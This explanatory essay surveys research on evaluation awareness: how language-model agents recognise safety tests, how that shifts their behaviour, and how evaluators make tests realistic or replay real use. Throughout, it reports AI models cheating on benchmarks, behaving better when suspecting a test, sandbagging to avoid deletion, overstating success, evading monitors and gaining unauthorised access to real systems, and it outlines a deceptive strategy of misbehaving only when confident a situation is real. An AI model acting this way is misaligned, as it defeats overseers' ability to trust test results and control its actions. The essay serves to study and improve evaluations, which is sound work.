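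A pilot in a ground simulator knows that a crash can't kill anyone, and may take more risks than in a real aircraft. The lack of danger, as well as the poor picture, may help explain why Grantham's pilots landed harder in the ground simulator than in TIFS. Pilots can at least tell the engineers if they flew less carefully.

A flight policy that receives only speeds and angles has no concept of a test or of danger. It can still learn to rely on a quirk of the surrogate, like the robots that learned to slide along simulated walls. Engineers can fix this by removing the quirk.

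A language-model agent may infer from a file name or an odd request that it is in a test, and act on that inference. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Removing one clue may not help, because the agent can reach the same conclusion from another. But the agent understands language, so researchers can tell it that it is in a test and measure how its behavior changes.

An agent can also believe that a test is real and still act differently in real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that sets up a company's security systems in a convincing test, then is deployed in a cybersecurity role that the test didn't represent accurately. In that case the fifth premise holds but another fails.

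### Mismatch as a clue

Flight engineers usually treat a mismatch as harmless if pilots don't notice it, which is the idea behind the MUAD envelope. For a language-model agent, a mismatch can have no effect on the task and still change the result. Suppose a test copy of a shop handles refunds exactly as the real shop does, but every customer has the surname Smith. The agent doesn't need the surname to issue a refund, but it may notice the coincidence and conclude that the customers are invented.

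Weak clues can also combine into strong evidence. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a session is a test, and each clue it finds is twice as common in tests as in real use. If the clues are independent, each one doubles the odds. Five clues raise them to 32 to 100, a probability of 24 percent, and ten raise them to 1,024 to 100, or 91 percent. A developer who checked the ten differences one at a time would have found each one minor. An engineer can total the delays in an aircraft and compare the sum with a limit, but can't do the same with clues because nobody has a complete list of the ones an agent might use.

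### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the study asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

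Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models each answered up to five questions about every transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each company that keeps its models closed, the newest model did best.

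The figures depend on how researchers run the study. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, 11 percent of the variation in scores came from which model had written the conversation. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. Small differences between models in such rankings therefore mean little, though the general rise is harder to attribute to study design. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

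A model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention it unprompted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent, so counting only the mentions would have suggested that recognition fell when it had risen.

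*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of six models, could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but the models may not use it. The classifier could also be picking up on differences in subject or style between the test prompts and the real ones.

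The highest recent figure comes from the tests behind the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. A model this suspicious may well have the same thought during real work, and if the thought is equally common there, it can't make the model behave differently in the test than in real use.

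Anthropic's figure for the model is lower because it measures something narrower. In the company's system card, the safety report published with a model, an automated judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who doesn't know the direction can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its test results suggest.

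### What happens when researchers change the suspicion

To learn which way suspicion shifts an agent's behavior, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep the test the same. Comparing runs where agents voice suspicion with runs where they don't isn't enough, because agents probably voice suspicion most often in the crudest tests, where they might behave differently anyway.

Hobbhahn (2025), of the evaluation company Apollo Research, describes an experiment of this kind in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove its recognition that it was being tested, and decreased when they inserted that recognition. Recognising the test therefore made the model look better than it otherwise would have. But any edit to a model's reasoning could change its behaviour, regardless of the edit's content.

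*WARP* covers 4,608 runs by six models on four benchmarks, in which browser agents come across hidden instructions meant to hijack them. Adding a statement that the task was an evaluation reduced the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark. An unrelated statement of the same length, used as a control, did not.

Suspicion may affect the original score at least as much as the statement did. When asked, the models judged more than half of the runs to be tests even without the statement. Suppose they were suspicious in half of the runs without the statement and in all of them with it. If suspicion has the same effect in every run, removing it would raise the success rate by another 10.9 points, so the unaltered benchmark would understate the danger by that much. If the models were already suspicious in two-thirds of the runs, the error would be twice as large. Both estimates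 assume that the models were suspicious before they were asked.

Two versions of a model can respond very differently to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task that offers an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. peralice then added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Fable 5.1 cheated in 53 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 7 percent.

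peralice calls the work tentative and deliberately picked the most telling cue from earlier experiments, so the size of the drop may not be typical. The same post gives another reason for caution about Fable 5.2's good behaviour. The model almost never cheated on most of peralice's purpose-built traps, but it did exploit a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. It may have learned to avoid recognisable traps without becoming much more honest.

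*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The decisions were similar but not identical, so part of the gap may come from harder situations in the tests.

Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one moved the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between these two rates were the ones that most often misstated the objective. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would obey in real work.

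This may explain why peralice's added line worked so well on Fable 5.2, since the line states roughly what the benchmark measures. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a result consistent with this explanation. The open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its abilities than when it suspected a test of its safety.

A single rate of evaluation awareness can therefore include two opposite effects. Suppose an agent complies with 60 percent of risky requests in real use. In a test, it suspects an ability test half the time and complies with 80 percent, and suspects a safety test the other half and complies with 40 percent. Its average is still 60 percent, but only because the two effects happen to cancel. In a slightly different test, where it suspected a safety test three-quarters of the time and an ability test otherwise,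 the average would be 50 percent.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this when testing whether an agent working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research. A second language model plays the user and invents the output of the agent's tools. With the original software, the second model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, so the researchers recorded how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, communicates and copied its tools and message formats.

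They then tested whether the surroundings or the task made models suspicious. They summarised real coding jobs from their own institute and ran them again in the simulated surroundings. When shown a real session and a simulated one, most models picked out the simulated one less than half the time, and the best model did so 62 percent of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage research, every model they compared still found the session more test-like than real work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested likewise depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked.

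Adding detail to the surroundings can't make an implausible task plausible. Souly and colleagues think some of the agents' suspicion may be unavoidable, because the tests concern high-stakes work that agents probably don't do yet. They add that if agents later receive the same tasks in real use, the agents should become suspicious there too, so the test would still represent their behaviour fairly.

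None of the four models sabotaged anything. But when the agent voiced suspicion, the second model could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Rewinding may find conversations in which the agent isn't suspicious, or only ones in which its suspicion doesn't show. Souly and colleagues expect the difference to be minor for current models, though it would grow if evaluators searched harder.

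Developers can replay a real situation instead of inventing one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. To check whether the replays looked real, they had GPT-5.2 write the responses in every setting and had separate copies of it judge them.

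| Setting | Judged to be a test when asked (%) | Voiced suspicion of an alignment test (%) | Reasoned about graders or oversight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on a score | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100.00 | 0.000 | 29.06 |

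The judges mostly relied on simple clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mistook for tests were largely from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

Replays also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

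The largest error shows that a surrogate can mispredict even when the model can't tell it from the target. Some models had used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real service, and a smaller part to changes in what users asked.

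Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so there is no recorded output to return. Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the missing output. In side-by-side comparisons, a judge who was guessing would mistake the simulated session for the real one 50 percent of the time. The judge did so 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had no extra information, and 49.5 percent when it had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

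Replays are least useful for rare or new dangers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays, and old conversations can't show what a model would do with a power that no earlier model had. Developers can build tests from past incidents, and OpenAI reports that improving its models on such tests made them safer in real use.

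Measuring real use avoids the problem of recognition because there is no surrogate to recognize. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of monitor evasion in about 2 percent and of overstated success in about another 2 percent. Such figures can be collected only after people have started using the agent.

### Tests that reach the real world

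Agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's August 2026 report, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Software agents tested on a surrogate may therefore be able to reach real systems, even when their tasks are artificial.

An agent's belief that it is in a simulation can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. An agent that is less careful when it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous even if that belief is usually correct.

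### Which results are still usable

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that a model's awareness of being tested compromises the conclusions evaluators draw from their tests, unless they do something about it. The worry is greatest for a deceptive model, which Apollo Research (2026) warns could appear harmless in every test and behave differently after release.

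*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a deceptive model doesn't need to recognise tests, because it can behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real. With ordinary tests, that could be easy. In the replay study, GPT-5.2 took about 95 percent of real conversations to be real, but at most about 1 percent of those in ordinary tests. If half of all conversations were ordinary tests, the ones it took to be real would be real about 99 percent of the time. If the tests were replays, it would be right only half the time. GPT-5.2 showed no sign of following such a strategy, and the calculation covers everyday conversations, not the rare opportunities that a deceptive model might wait for.

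Tests of ability are more reliable, because recognising a test doesn't give a model a skill it lacks, though it can help the model cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers. Evaluators can find this kind of cheating by reading what the model did. A deliberately low score is harder to detect. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. A high score earned without cheating is therefore still good evidence of ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

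A similar rule for tests of behaviour, to trust bad results and doubt good ones, works when a model behaves more carefully because it suspects a test, as in Hobbhahn's experiment and on the benchmark in *WARP*. But Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences, and Hsu and Arnesen's agents did worse in tests than in real use. Misbehaviour in a test shows that the model is capable of it, but the measured rate could be higher or lower than in real use.

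Evaluators already discount these results to different degrees. UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by two later Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but said it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested had changed their behaviour. METR went further in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which assessed AI companies' agents, and gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

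Evaluators can measure the effect of suspicion, so discarding all such tests seems too strong. If telling the model the test's name or objective barely changes the result, the original figure deserves more trust than a high rate of awareness alone would suggest. If the result shifts by 27 points, as Fable 5.2's cheating rate did, the original figure is a poor guide to real use. The check is weaker for a model that is already suspicious in nearly every run, like the pre-release Mythos 5.2, because a cue can hardly make it more suspicious. Evaluators then have to reduce the suspicion, for example by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. Outside evaluators can't do this if they can only send the model messages, which is why Apollo Research argues that they need deeper access.
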